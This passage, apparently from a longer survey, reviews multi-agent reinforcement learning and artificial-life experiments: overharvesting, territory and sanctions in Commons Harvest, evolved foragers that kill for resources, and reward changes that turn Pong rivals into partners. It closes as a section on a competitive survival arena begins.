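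### Harm without a weapon

Agents can be in conflict without using weapons. In the second phase, they had almost stopped firing, yet they were ruining one another's harvest faster than at any other time.

An agent that knocks out a rival gets the apples the rival would have picked, but an agent that overharvests also reduces its own later harvests. If it takes the last apple in a patch, it gains one point, and neither it nor its neighbours can harvest there again. It takes the apple because its share of the loss is small or because a neighbour would have taken it anyway. Overharvesting doesn't require targeting another agent, so a designer who looks only for aimed attacks will miss it.

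In Perolat and colleagues' game, an agent with no apples scores nothing, but where agents must eat to live, overharvesting can kill them. In *Normative Feeling*, Anagnou, Polani and Salge (2025) simulated 100 evolved agents that fed from a single shared resource, which renewed by an average of ten units per step. Each agent used 0.1 units of energy per round, died when its energy fell below zero, and reproduced when it rose above ten. Its inherited traits included how much it tried to eat on each turn and a "mood", a number that rose or fell with events and changed how much it ate.

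When the agents only competed for food, selection favoured those that ate more when their mood was bad. The resource ran out and the population collapsed, although the agents could harm each other only by eating. To prevent destruction in such a world, a designer has to limit what agents can take or give them a reason to take less.

### Territory and inequality

Ownership can give an agent a reason to harvest sustainably. An agent that keeps others off a patch gets all of the patch's future apples, so it benefits from letting them regrow, like the lone agent that learned to harvest sustainably. Perolat and colleagues tested this by giving the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent learned to hold a small part of the map and drive others out. It kept its apples growing and earned more than the other eleven, which stripped most of the area open to them. People in similar laboratory games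 and some fishing communities have also divided resources into territories.

Walls make a territory easier to hold. In a second set of experiments, every agent had a beam, and the walls around four regions varied while the apples stayed in the same places. With one entrance to each region, rewards became much less equal. Whichever agent first learned to guard a region could take most of the apples for a long time. With two more entrances to each region, or no walls, being the first to learn this gave no advantage.

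Another map with single-entrance regions placed the apples closer together in one region, where they regrew faster. The first successful agent kept its lead throughout training on this map, while other agents eventually caught up on the map with equally productive regions.

Exclusion can therefore protect a resource while making rewards less equal, and the layout of the map affects how unequal they become. Efficiency does not measure this inequality. If one agent collects 200 apples and eleven collect 20 each, the group has the same efficiency as if all twelve collected 35, but equality falls from 1 to 0.61. A designer who wants sustainable harvests and fairly equal rewards could give each agent its own region, so that no agent has to win one by force, although Perolat and colleagues did not try this.

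*SocialJax* includes these layouts as separate test environments. Its closed version has two rooms, each with several patches and a single entry that an agent can defend with its beam. In the open version, agents cannot defend any room, and the apples survive only if every agent leaves the last one in each patch.

### When a hit is a sanction

Anagnou and colleagues define punishment as harm that one agent does to another for violating an explicit criterion, such as a limit on how much to take. "Sanction" has a similar meaning here. An agent that fires at whoever comes near its patch is attacking, while one that fires only at agents that take the last apple is sanctioning them, even though the beam and its effect are the same. Most of the firing in Perolat and colleagues' game was probably attack, since it spread to times when apples were plentiful. A designer can check whether agents are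 sanctioning by comparing how often they hit careless harvesters with how often they hit careful ones.

The rules can make sanctioning more or less attractive than attacking. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of Harvest in which a hit takes 50 points, the value of 50 apples, from the target and one point from the agent that fires. The target stays in play, so the agent that fires gets no apples from the hit unless the target learns to keep away or pick less, whereas a time-out frees apples immediately. Replacing the time-out with a fine therefore removes most of the gain from attacking a harmless neighbour, although a well-aimed fine could still drive a neighbour off a patch.

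Standard learners did not reach the best outcome even when they could fine one another. Wei and colleagues found that agents collected more in total than these learners, and shared it more evenly, when their learning objective also gave weight to other agents' future rewards and to an equal distribution.

In a second version of their simulation, Anagnou and colleagues allowed sanctions. Each agent looked at what the previous ten agents had eaten and sanctioned any that had taken more than its own inherited threshold. A sanction removed 0.6 units of the target's energy, as much as an agent used to stay alive for six rounds, and used up 0.06 units of the sanctioning agent's energy. An agent that ate too much could lose six units in a round if ten others sanctioned it. The populations now evolved to eat less in a bad mood, and the resource lasted. Once this response had evolved, a bad mood alone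 could make agents hold back, which reduced the need for sanctions.

These agents set their own limits, because the threshold is inherited and can mutate. An agent whose threshold mutated to near zero would punish almost everyone, and its sanctions would be ordinary attacks. Anagnou and colleagues propose a further test for norms, which is that different populations can settle on different patterns of behaviour in the same environment. Competition fails this test because it drives every population towards greater consumption.

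### Agents that punish harmless behaviour

A sanction protects a resource only if agents apply it to behaviour that does harm. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes a world in which agents also learn to punish something harmless. Eight agents, drawn from a population of twelve, collect berries of many colours worth four points each. Berries are plentiful, so agents have no reason to fight over them. One colour is poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent starts getting only one point per berry. By then it has eaten many other berries, so it can't easily learn which one did the damage.

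An agent loses 20 points each time it fires its beam, and the agent it hits loses 35. In two of the three versions of the world, eating the poisonous berry is taboo. An agent that eats one changes colour in the other agents' view but not its own, and the first agent to hit it receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15. One of those two versions also has a "silly rule" that marks agents for eating a certain harmless berry.

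Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, and they soon stopped firing because firing only lost them points. With a taboo, they first learned to hit marked agents and then learned to avoid the poisonous berry, since the punishment came much sooner than the poison's effects. The group scored higher than it did without a taboo, even after subtracting the points lost to punishment.

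The silly rule, an extra taboo, helped further for a while. Köster and colleagues trained 15 separate populations in each version and divided training into ten periods. Groups with the extra taboo earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, and the differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after a correction for making ten comparisons. Their explanation is that an extra taboo produces more offenders early on, which gives agents more practice at punishing. That skill works for any rule, whereas agents have to learn which berry to avoid for each rule separately.

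Further tests support this account. When trained agents were placed alone in a room with a single berry or a marked agent, those trained with the silly rule avoided the poisonous berry more and went after marked agents faster. Among populations trained with only the poison taboo, those that punished more early on tended to spend less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With the silly rule, the correlation was weaker, at −0.39, and could have been due to chance.

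An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), also examined hits on unmarked agents. Some populations with only the poison taboo learned to hit marked agents accurately but later went back to hitting unmarked ones, while populations with the silly rule did not. A misdirected hit loses the group 55 points, compared with 20 for a justified one.

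For a designer, the reward for punishing matters more than the silliness of the rule. The agents learned to hit marked agents because each such hit earned 15 points, whether or not the marked agent had done any harm. If the environment marked careful harvesters, the same agents would presumably learn to punish careful harvesting. The researchers set the taboos, the marks and the reward, so the experiment shows how agents learn to enforce a rule, but not where a good rule would come from.

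Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let the agents choose the rule. Every agent could see all the sanctions in the group, trained a classifier to tell approved from disapproved behaviour, and had a built-in motive to punish in line with the group. Shared norms emerged, and the researchers studied when these helped the group. They don't necessarily help, because an agent that copies the group's sanctions will also copy bad ones.

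Agents can learn what the rules are without a weapon. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents that never punished one another inferred rules from the behavior of experienced agents, passed them on as the population changed, and converged on shared rules even when they began with none. These agents complied with the rules they inferred, but the experiments did not address why a selfish agent would comply, for example to avoid sanctions.

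### Sharing restraint and sharing work

In Commons Harvest, every agent helps by doing less. Other shared resources last only if some agents do extra work, which makes fairness harder to achieve. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) compared the two situations. A coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly rewrote the prompts, feedback and helper functions that another language model used to write programs for playing Gathering and Cleanup. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents leave the orchard to clear waste from a river. An agent loses a point for each cleaning shot, but everyone benefits.

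In Gathering, asking for the highest total reward was enough to produce equality above 0.94 in all four runs. In Cleanup, the same goal led to programs in which some agents always cleaned. With Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the programs, average equality was 0.55, and the worst-off agent's reward was about -211. When the goal was to raise the worst-off agent's reward, equality rose to 0.98 and that agent earned 290, while efficiency fell only from 3.20 to 3.16. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same change in goal reduced efficiency more, from 3.12 to 2.57.

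The coding agent added an explicit fairness mechanism in all four Cleanup runs that aimed to help the worst-off agent, and in none of the four that aimed for total reward. In three of the runs with a mechanism, agents took turns cleaning. In the fourth, all the agents switched together between cleaning and picking, depending on how much waste had built up. The coding agent's instructions had not mentioned rotation.

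Gallego concludes that efficiency also brings fairness when every agent faces the same temptation, but that fairness needs a designed mechanism when the burden falls unequally. The claim about equal temptation depends on the set-up. As in Gallego's other Gathering experiment, all the agents ran the same program, so Gallego treats the results as solutions to a coordination problem. Perolat and colleagues' agents also faced identical rules and a dilemma about restraint, but their rewards became very unequal wherever a wall made a region easy to defend.

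*OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested frontier language models in groups of five, using versions of Harvest and Cleanup where each agent saw and pursued only its own reward. Some models made progress, but none fully resolved either dilemma.

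## Evolved foragers that can kill each other for resources

Agents in Gathering and Commons Harvest earn points for apples, so researchers decide what the agents pursue by setting the points. Some simulated worlds instead have evolved agents that feed, move, fight and reproduce without earning points. To discourage killing in these worlds, a designer has to set up food, bodies and reproduction so that killers don't have more offspring than their neighbours.

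### Hawks, ravens and starlings

Burtsev and Turchin (2006), in *Evolution of cooperative strategies from first principles*, simulated evolving foragers that could kill each other for resources, to test theories of cooperation. In models such as Hawk-Dove, researchers choose a short list of strategies and calculate which one wins. Burtsev and Turchin instead gave each agent a few senses, a few elementary actions and a small neural network linking the two, and let mutation and selection assemble strategies from these parts.

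The world is a grid of 30 by 30 cells whose opposite edges join. Each cell receives a fixed amount of food at regular intervals, whatever the agents do. Any number of agents can share a cell, so food is the only limit on their numbers. The remaining rules appear in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), on the blog The Panda's Thumb:

- An agent senses food and other agents in its own cell and in the cells ahead, to the left and to the right, but not behind. It also senses how much energy it has stored.
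- Eating adds to the store, and every other action uses some of it up.
- An agent can attack another and take its resources.
- An agent reproduces by dividing. The offspring starts in the same cell with half of the parent's store and a copy of its network, in which some connections may have mutated.
- Each agent carries a marker, a string of ten digits that it inherits from its parent. Agents can measure how much another agent's marker differs from their own.

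At first, an agent ate if its cell held food, moved forward if the next cell did, and otherwise divided. Every other connection in its network was zero, so agents did not attack or avoid each other until a mutation linked seeing a neighbour to an action.

Turchin and Burtsev ran the world with and without the ability to sense markers, and different strategies evolved.

| Markers | Strategy | Behaviour | Food it needs |
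|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Dove | Never attacks, and tries to escape from agents it sees | Evolves even when food is scarce |
| Hidden | Hawk | Enters other cells to attack and rob | Evolves even when food is scarce |
| Hidden | Bourgeois | Stays in its cell, attacks intruders and ignores neighbours | Enough in one cell for a resident |
| Visible | Cooperative dove | Leaves cells that hold similar agents, so as not to compete with them, and ignores dissimilar ones | No threshold reported |
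| Visible | Raven | Leaves cells that hold similar agents, and attacks dissimilar ones | Evolves even when food is scarce |
| Visible | Starling | Shares a cell with similar agents, and the group attacks intruders together | Enough in one cell for several residents |

The food thresholds depend on how much an agent eats between deliveries. Suppose it eats four units. If a cell receives three, an agent that stays there starves, so only wanderers survive. If it receives six, one resident can live there and save two units towards offspring, so the cell becomes worth defending. A group of three residents needs at least twelve. When cells could support a resident and markers were hidden, the bourgeois strategy came to dominate the population.

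The bourgeois strategy resembles Maynard Smith and Parker's convention that the finder fights and the latecomer retreats. Players in their game know who came first, whereas Turchin and Burtsev's agents evolved to behave differently at home than as intruders.

In Gathering, plentiful apples removed the reason to shoot. Among these foragers, more food per cell made it possible to stay in one place, but residents still fought raiders to keep what they had. Adding food to a world like this will probably lead to better-defended territories and may not end the violence.

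Starlings are the clearest case of cooperation in the experiment, because several agents join in a defence that benefits them all. But they cooperate only with agents that look like themselves, and they do it by attacking others. Ravens spare similar agents and prey on the rest. Group hunting did not evolve, and Turchin and Burtsev suspect this was because the agents had no way to travel together. The limits on movement may therefore have prevented a more destructive strategy.

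### Why agents spare their relatives

Similar markers usually mean common ancestry. Biologists explain help between relatives by kin selection, the spread of a gene through its effects on other carriers of the same gene. Under Hamilton's rule, which dates from 1964, a gene for helping spreads if

rB > C,

where B is the benefit to the recipient, C the cost to the helper, and r their relatedness, which is 0 for strangers and 1 for identical copies. The same reasoning applies to harm. A gene for killing spreads if the killer gains more than r times what the victim loses.

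Suppose a victim holds 100 units of energy and 60 of them reach the killer. Killing a stranger gains 60 units. Killing a relative with relatedness r = 0.5 gains 60 but carries a loss of 50, for a net gain of 10. Killing a near-copy leaves the shared genes about 40 units worse off. If a fraction f of the victim's energy reaches the killer, killing for food benefits the killer's genes only when f is larger than r. The calculation leaves out the victim's future offspring, which would make killing a relative even worse for the killer's genes, and any food that the victim's death leaves for others.

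Agents that reproduce by dividing are surrounded by near-copies of themselves, so even a small loss of resources in transfer protects their relatives, though it does little to protect strangers. This is consistent with the behavior of the ravens, which attacked only agents with dissimilar markers.

In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) tested what kin selection requires in a population of agents whose neural networks evolve continuously. Parents evolved to feed their infants where infants had difficulty surviving alone, even though each unit of food an infant gained was a unit its parent lost. This happened only when agents could recognise kin and offspring also stayed near their parents (population viscosity). Turchin and Burtsev's world met both conditions, since agents could sense markers and newborns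 started in the parent's cell.

A designer who wants agents to spare strangers can't rely on visible markers or kinship. The markers made ravens possible as well as starlings, and a world that mixes lineages has less kinship to build on.

### How much of a victim reaches its killer

PolyWorld is an artificial ecology that Larry Yaeger built in the early 1990s. Its agents can see, move, eat, mate and fight, and a killed agent turns into a block of food. Agents have two kinds of energy, health and food value, according to *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior*, a seminar summary from Tel Aviv University. Health determines an agent's strength in a fight, and food value determines how much a predator gets from eating the agent.

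For a while, Yaeger's runs produced only populations that he called "indolent cannibals". These agents never went far from their parents or offspring, and they mated with, killed and ate one another on the spot (Ars Electronica festival catalogue, 1993). In *Polyworld Movies*, a page of annotated videos, Yaeger traces this to a rule he had written that gave newborns a good supply of energy without taking any from their parents. He had not foreseen the result.

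If a newborn arrives with 100 free units of energy, and producing and killing it uses up 30, each child gives the adults a net 70 units and they never have to look for food. If the 100 units come from the parents' stores, the cycle loses 30 units every time. Yaeger changed the rule so that parents handed over a share of their energy set by their genes. Clusters and moving swarms still appeared, but static cannibal populations never returned. This is a developer's recollection of successive versions of a program, without a controlled comparison, but the size of the change makes it fairly convincing.

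Borkowski (2008), in *Cellular automata model of macroevolution*, used a rule under which a victim always dies but only part of its energy reaches the attacker. The rest disappears. Each agent occupies one site on a grid and carries two strings of eight bits. The acquiring mask A represents its ability to take resources, and the defence mask D its exposure to being eaten. A defence mask with fewer 1s is better armour. An attack is possible if the attacker's acquiring mask and the victim's defence mask have a 1 in the same position. Let S be the string of positions where both have a 1, and read all the strings as binary numbers. If the victim holds energy E, the attacker receives

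E × (S/A) × (S/D).

The fraction S/A is small when the attacker has abilities that are useless against this victim. The fraction S/D is small when the victim has exposed points that the attacker can't reach. An attacker with the mask 11101111 (239) can eat almost anything. A parent uses resources to armour its offspring, in proportion to 255 − D, where D is the offspring's defence mask. The formula gives the following results for four victims.

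| Victim's defence mask | Value of D | Price of the armour | Share of energy reaching the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11111111 | 255 | 0 | 94% |
| 10000000 | 128 | 127 | 54% |
| 00101100 | 44 | 211 | 18% |
| 00000001 | 1 | 254 | 0.4% |

(Borkowski gives 5% for the mask 10000000, which doesn't match the formula.) Each unit spent on armour lowers this attacker's share by roughly the same amount. But an attacker with the acquiring mask 00000001, which specialises in the best-armoured victim, still gets all of that victim's energy.

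These agents killed each other despite the wasted energy. Agents whose acquiring mask is all 1s produce their own energy, as plants do, and gain 50 units each time they act. Any other agent has to kill to eat, so it kills even if it collects only a fifth of its victim's energy. The waste affected which killers survived and how victims evolved. Simulations began with a single unarmoured plant. Improvements in the plants' armour later triggered a mass extinction, after which heavily armoured plants dominated.

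The numbers of very effective killers also fell, sometimes to zero, because they quickly reduced their local prey. The prey then recovered, less efficient killers spread, and the cycle began again when an efficient one arrived or evolved.

Borkowski had to forbid a mask of eight 0s, a defence that would make its bearer impossible to attack. Whenever Borkowski allowed it, an immune plant appeared and every other lineage collapsed. Where an agent can crowd others out, complete protection can therefore be as destructive as a strong weapon.

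*An Evolving Ecosystems Approach to Generating Complex Agent Behaviour* (Pichler and Cañamero, 2007) describes an ecosystem in which each agent keeps one store of energy for living and another for reproduction, and divides when the reproductive store is full enough. Other agents can sense how full an agent's reproductive store is. A corpse contains only this store, so its value depends on how much energy the victim had saved for reproduction. The energy in a corpse fades over time.

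Agents often avoided others whose stores were low, and sometimes approached and chased those whose stores were high. If the agent being chased reproduced, its store emptied and the pursuer stopped chasing it. This illustrates how the payoff of an attack falls when the target has less to seize. Pichler and Cañamero describe this behavior from observation and didn't measure how often it happened. They also caution against reading intent into the chases, since the agents could distinguish another agent from an energy source or an obstacle only by combining signals.

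Their agents can injure each other only by colliding. An agent that rams another inflicts damage in proportion to its own mass and suffers damage in proportion to the mass of the lighter of the two. An agent of mass 3 that rams one of mass 1 does three times as much harm as it suffers. If the lighter agent rams the heavier one, both suffer equally. The rule favours heavy attackers, though larger bodies also use more energy.

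### A world of sixty thousand agents

Researchers have been building digital ecologies like these for more than thirty years. In Tierra, which Thomas Ray created around the same time as PolyWorld, the organisms are computer programs that copy themselves. According to Monash University's *Lectures 11&12*, the computer's memory is their space, program code is their matter and processor time is their energy. Neural MMO, a later project modelled on online games, brought large populations to reinforcement learning. *DIRT*, by Wang, Van Amburg and colleagues, compares simulators and classifies the second version of Neural MMO as a world for more than 10,000 agents, which learn from rewards and die but are never born.

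Wang and colleagues built a simulator with births and deaths but no reward. Its central rule is that biomass, the material that makes up bodies, is never created or destroyed. A parent must give each newborn a fixed amount of it, and agents gain more biomass by eating it off the ground. Energy is not conserved, and the biomass on the ground keeps producing it.

Joseph Bejjani, Aaron Walsman and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute used this simulator to study how the size of a world and the quality of agents' senses affect what evolves. The institute's article *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) quotes Walsman as saying that an agent changes only through mutation. Each agent has its own network of about 22,500 numbers, and its offspring receive copies with small random changes. The largest world had 1,024 by 1,024 squares, and its population passed 60,000.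 Most runs lasted two million steps.

Conserving biomass rules out Yaeger's mistake, because a newborn's body always comes from its parent's. Killing also moves food around without destroying it, though where the food ends up can matter a great deal. In one of the Kempner team's worlds, a strip of water bordered a beach, and agents that wandered onto land often failed to find the way back and died there, leaving their biomass on the sand. In one run, the uneaten biomass on land had nearly doubled after 50,000 steps, and too little remained in the water to feed a large population. The last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

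Agents in this world could not attack each other, but where they died still ruined their food supply. When the team gave agents a compass, some evolved to walk inland, eat the remains of the dead and return to the water. In worlds of 512 by 512 squares, all four populations with a compass learned this and survived, while all four without one died out.

### Rare attacks that usually kill

The team allowed attacks in another world, called Ocean. An attack kills every agent in a 3×3-square area and takes a step that the attacker could have spent eating or moving. Victims drop their resources where they die. The team compared agents that could see the 7×7 squares around them with agents that could sense only their compass direction and the resources on their own square. The table gives averages over four runs per setting.

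| World width | Sighted: population | Sighted: attacks per 1,000 steps | Sighted: kills per attack | Blind: population | Blind: attacks per 1,000 steps | Blind: kills per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 63,198 | 15 | 0.73 | 22,788 | 65 | 0.24 |
| 512 | 16,345 | 15 | 0.75 | 7,323 | 45 | 0.38 |
| 256 | 4,213 | 14 | 0.76 | 2,473 | 21 | 0.69 |
| 128 | 1,092 | 11 | 0.78 | 848 | 148 | 0.85 |

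Sighted agents attacked on only about one step in seventy and made about 0.75 kills per attack. The team calls this a success rate of about 75%, but one attack can kill several agents, and in two of the runs with blind agents the average was above one kill per attack.

Attacks were rare but still killed many agents. In the largest world, agents averaged 15 attacks per 1,000 steps of life, with 0.73 kills per attack, or about 11 kills per 1,000 steps. If all agents faced the same risk, about two thirds of them would die in attacks within 100 steps. A population of 63,000 would lose almost 700 agents per step, and births replaced them. By the same calculation, blind agents in that world made about 15 kills per 1,000 steps. Sight therefore reduced kills by roughly a quarter and attacks by more than three quarters, so most of the attacks it prevented would have killed no one.

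Sight also helped the agents feed. Sighted agents moved less and ate more often than blind ones, and in the biggest world their population was nearly three times as large. Agents that saw only the eight squares around them behaved much like blind ones, so the benefit required seeing farther ahead.

The blind results are less reliable, particularly in small worlds. In the smallest world, one run ended in extinction with an attack rate of 562 per 1,000 steps, which raised the average. The other three runs had rates between 6 and 16, similar to the sighted agents'. In some runs, blind agents also gathered in clusters, where a single attack can hit many neighbours, so high kill rates there may be a poor measure of aim.

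### Weakening the attack

A fully grown agent has 10 health points. In the main experiments, one attack did 10 points of damage, enough to kill any agent. The team then reran the Ocean world of 256 by 256 squares with sighted agents and weaker attacks, four times with attacks of 5 points and four times with attacks of 2.5.

Halving the damage sharply reduced both the number of attacks and the kills per attack. Populations grew larger, agents moved and ate more often, and living agents held a larger share of the world's biomass. Halving the damage again had little further effect. The team published the results as curves without a table, so the direction and rough order of the effects are clearer than their sizes.

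Part of the fall in kills per attack would have happened even if no agent had changed its behaviour, because killing an adult at full health now takes two hits, or four at the lowest strength. The fall in attacks is the evidence that the agents evolved differently. The team's explanation is that a less lethal attack is less useful, so selection favours it less and agents get better at foraging instead of fighting.

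The expected gain from an attack also suggests why the second reduction mattered less. Suppose an attack hits its target 75% of the time, and an attacker gives up after a miss. If one hit kills, the attacker gets 0.75 kills per attack. If a kill takes two hits, the attacker succeeds 56% of the time and uses 1.75 attacks on average, which gives 0.32 kills per attack. If it takes four hits, the attacker gets 0.12. Each attack takes one step, so attacking beats foraging when the kills per attack, multiplied by the number of foraging steps a corpse is worth, exceed one. These numbers are invented, and they leave out healing between hits, which would make weak attacks even less effective.

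| Damage per hit | Hits to kill an adult | Kills per attack | Gain per attack if a corpse is worth 3 steps | Gain per attack if a corpse is worth 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 1.2 |

When a corpse is worth three steps, the first halving of the weapon's strength turns attacking from a clear net gain into a slight net loss. Selection then removes most of the attackers, so weakening the weapon further has little effect. When a corpse is worth ten steps, even the weakest attack yields a net gain. The effect of weakening a weapon therefore depends on how much a victim is worth.

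Newborns in these runs started with 5 health points, so a half-strength attack could still kill one in a single hit. An agent that chose its targets by health could keep benefiting from attacks on newborns after attacks on adults had stopped being worthwhile.

In Hawk-Dove, milder injuries encourage fighting because they weaken the deterrent without shrinking the prize. In the Ocean world, the attacker gets the prize only by killing its victim and runs little risk if it strikes first, so less damage means less food for the attacker. Before adjusting the strength of a weapon, a designer needs to know whether damage mainly deters fighting or rewards it.

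### Rules the experiment kept fixed

The most important setting the Kempner team didn't vary is how much a corpse yields. In every run, a victim's resources fell to the ground, where others could collect them. The calculation above suggests that whether weakening the attack works at all depends on this amount. The team also kept the attack's area and energy cost fixed.

Because biomass is conserved, the victim's material has to go somewhere, which limits how a designer can reduce the yield from a kill. A designer could scatter the material over a wide area, or keep it out of reach until the killer has usually moved on. But the simulator doesn't conserve energy, so a rule like Borkowski's could destroy most of the victim's store. Destroying that energy should reduce killing more in the Ocean world than in Borkowski's, because Ocean agents can live by foraging.

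Changing the yield would probably have more effect in a large population than in a two-player game like Gathering, because in a crowd other agents take most of the food that a victim would have eaten. In *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), for example, where up to 10,000 evolved cells can share energy and fight, each cell's upkeep rises with crowding. The upkeep multiplier stays at 1 up to 800 cells, then grows with the square of the excess and reaches about 86 at 2,000. At that point, killing one cell lowers everyone's upkeep by about 0.16%. The killer gets the same saving as the bystanders, so nearly all of its incentive to attack has to come from what it takes from the victim.

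The team didn't test how scarcity affects killing either, since it varied the amount of food only in the beach world, where agents couldn't attack. Turchin and Burtsev's results suggest that the food supply could change how often agents fight, which agents fight, and why.

In a related test, agents attacked less often when newborns started with 1 health point and healed more slowly. The weaker newborns were no easier to kill, because a full-strength attack kills any agent in one hit. The team suspects that attacks fell because the newborns had to concentrate on feeding to grow.

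Four runs per setting can establish a large effect but not a moderate one. The team found that repeating a run with the same random seed doesn't reproduce it exactly, because of small differences in how graphics processors add numbers. To study extinction in the beach world, the team ran 32 populations at each larger setting and 64 at each smaller one, and estimated that populations died out in worlds of 128 by 128 squares at about 25 times the rate in worlds of 512 by 512. It didn't repeat the attack-strength test with that many populations, or in other world sizes.

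### Less killing and cooperation

With the weaker attack, agents left more of their neighbours alive and the population grew, but there is no evidence that any agent gave something up for another. The simplest explanation is that foraging had become a better use of a step than attacking. In Taylor-Davies and colleagues' work, by contrast, parents fed infants from their own stores, and Turchin and Burtsev's starlings acted together against an intruder.

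A designer could test whether peaceful behaviour lasts by taking a population that evolved under weak attacks, restoring the full damage and letting it go on evolving. If killing returned within a few generations, the earlier peace had depended only on attacks being weak. If it returned slowly or not at all, the agents had acquired behaviour that resists attackers, such as keeping their distance or defending one another. The Kempner team's ablations compared populations that evolved separately at each attack strength and didn't include this test.

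The agents' lack of memory also limits what could evolve. The Kempner agents choose each action from what they sense at that moment, so they can't avoid or punish a neighbour for an attack it made ten steps earlier. Strategies such as tit-for-tat are impossible, except where the evidence of an attack is still in view. Markers can partly replace memory, as in Turchin and Burtsev's model, where agents use a visible sign of ancestry to decide whom to spare.

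*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) evolved thousands of foragers, each with a recurrent network that gives it memory by carrying information from one step to the next. Its world extends the common-pool resource game behind Commons Harvest. Adding an attack to such a world would test whether evolved agents with memory learn to respond to aggression.

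Attacking can even help a group survive. In *Emotional Responses in Artificial Agent-Based Systems* (2014), agents are programmed to prey on one another and have no rule for cooperating. The more sophisticated of the two agent types still formed clusters whose members drew energy from one another, and these clusters survived harsh conditions that drove the simpler type to extinction. Counting attacks would make the clusters look violent, although belonging to one kept agents alive.

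Peace can also be temporary. In one PolyWorld run of about 1,000 generations, as Yaeger remembers it, long barriers divided the world into regions connected only at one edge. The agents in a region tended either all to fight or all to refrain, until agents with the other strategy came in through the gap and took over. These changes swept through the regions in visible waves.

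## Pong and Core War, from shared reward to pure combat

In an evolved ecology, a designer changes what an attack gains by adjusting food, bodies and weapons, but in a game with points, changing one number can be enough. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) did this in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turning two players of the video game Pong from rivals into partners. In the game Core War, at the other extreme, programs share a computer's memory and try to crash one another.

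### One number in Pong

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the ball gets past the other paddle. Tampuu and colleagues used a separate deep Q-network to control each paddle, with only the screen as input. The reward for conceding a point was always −1, while the reward for scoring, ρ, ranged from +1 to −1. At +1, the game is ordinary Pong, where one player's gain is the other's loss. At −1, both players lose a point whenever the ball goes out, so both do best by keeping it in play.

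The agents trained for 12.5 million steps at each setting, then played ten games. Tampuu and colleagues counted how often the paddles hit the ball before someone scored, and how often the ball bounced off a wall between hits, which happens when a player aims at a sharp angle. They also measured how long a player took to serve after scoring.

| Reward for scoring (ρ) | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Serving time (frames) |
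|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.6 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 | 0.01 | 393 |

Serving changed as ρ approached zero, and agents with ρ at or below zero had stopped choosing to serve. An agent that never chooses to serve waits about 400 frames until one of its occasional random actions serves the ball. If the server has a chance w of winning the next point, serving earns an average reward of wρ − (1 − w), which is positive only if w exceeds 1/(1 + ρ). The server needs a chance above 50% when ρ is 1, 67% when it is 0.5 and 80% when it is 0.25. When ρ is zero, the average reward for serving is never positive.

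Rallies changed much later, between −0.5 and −0.75, where they went from 6 hits to 410. Treating each point as a social dilemma helps to explain the delay. Suppose two cooperating players can keep a rally going forever, an attacking player always beats a cooperating one, and two attackers have equal chances. Then R = 0, T = ρ, S = −1 and P = (ρ − 1)/2. When ρ is between 0 and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Below zero, scoring is itself a loss, so greed disappears, but fear remains because conceding is worse. That makes it a Stag Hunt, and Peysakhovich and Lerer's threshold for cooperating becomes

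q* = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

At ρ = −0.25, a player should cooperate only if it thinks its partner is more than 60% likely to do the same. The threshold falls to 33% at ρ = −0.5 and 14% at ρ = −0.75. Real paddles also miss, which makes cooperating less attractive than these thresholds suggest. Tampuu and colleagues point out that if agents can't keep the ball in play for long, each does best by trying to score, because scoring carries a smaller penalty than conceding. Removing the reward for winning was therefore not enough, and scoring had to be penalized almost as heavily as conceding.

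The averages for the long rallies are rough, with standard deviations about as large as the averages, because agents rallied endlessly in some exchanges and not in others. To do this, both paddles moved to the top edge of the screen and hit the ball straight across. At the edge, a random action can push a paddle in only one direction, so it causes fewer misses. The peer-reviewed version, *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2017), put the rewards on a common scale so that the learning signal was equally strong at every setting. Rallies again lengthened abruptly at −0.75, although two games at that setting never reached the endless rally.

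With the conflict removed, the agents had little reason to play. Agents that could only lose points put off serving, since they lost none until the game started. A designer who penalises shared failure without rewarding shared success may end up with agents that do nothing. Once the agents can rally endlessly from the top edge, they also have nothing left to learn.

Competition taught agents more when the opponent was learning too. Tampuu and colleagues (2017) compared a competitive Pong agent trained against another learner with one trained against the game's built-in opponent. The first beat the second by an average of 21 to 2. The second had learned to exploit a weakness in the built-in opponent, and it lost on average to all four versions of a hand-written program that followed the ball. The agent trained against a learner beat three of these versions and lost to the strongest by 1.3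 points. Both agents were trained to win, so the comparison doesn't show whether competition teaches more than cooperation.

### When killing the rival ends the game

The players in Pong can't hurt each other. In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, Fanti (2023) varied the rewards in an arena where two agents carry short-range weapons. They collect healing items while a safe zone shrinks to nothing, and they lose health outside the zone.

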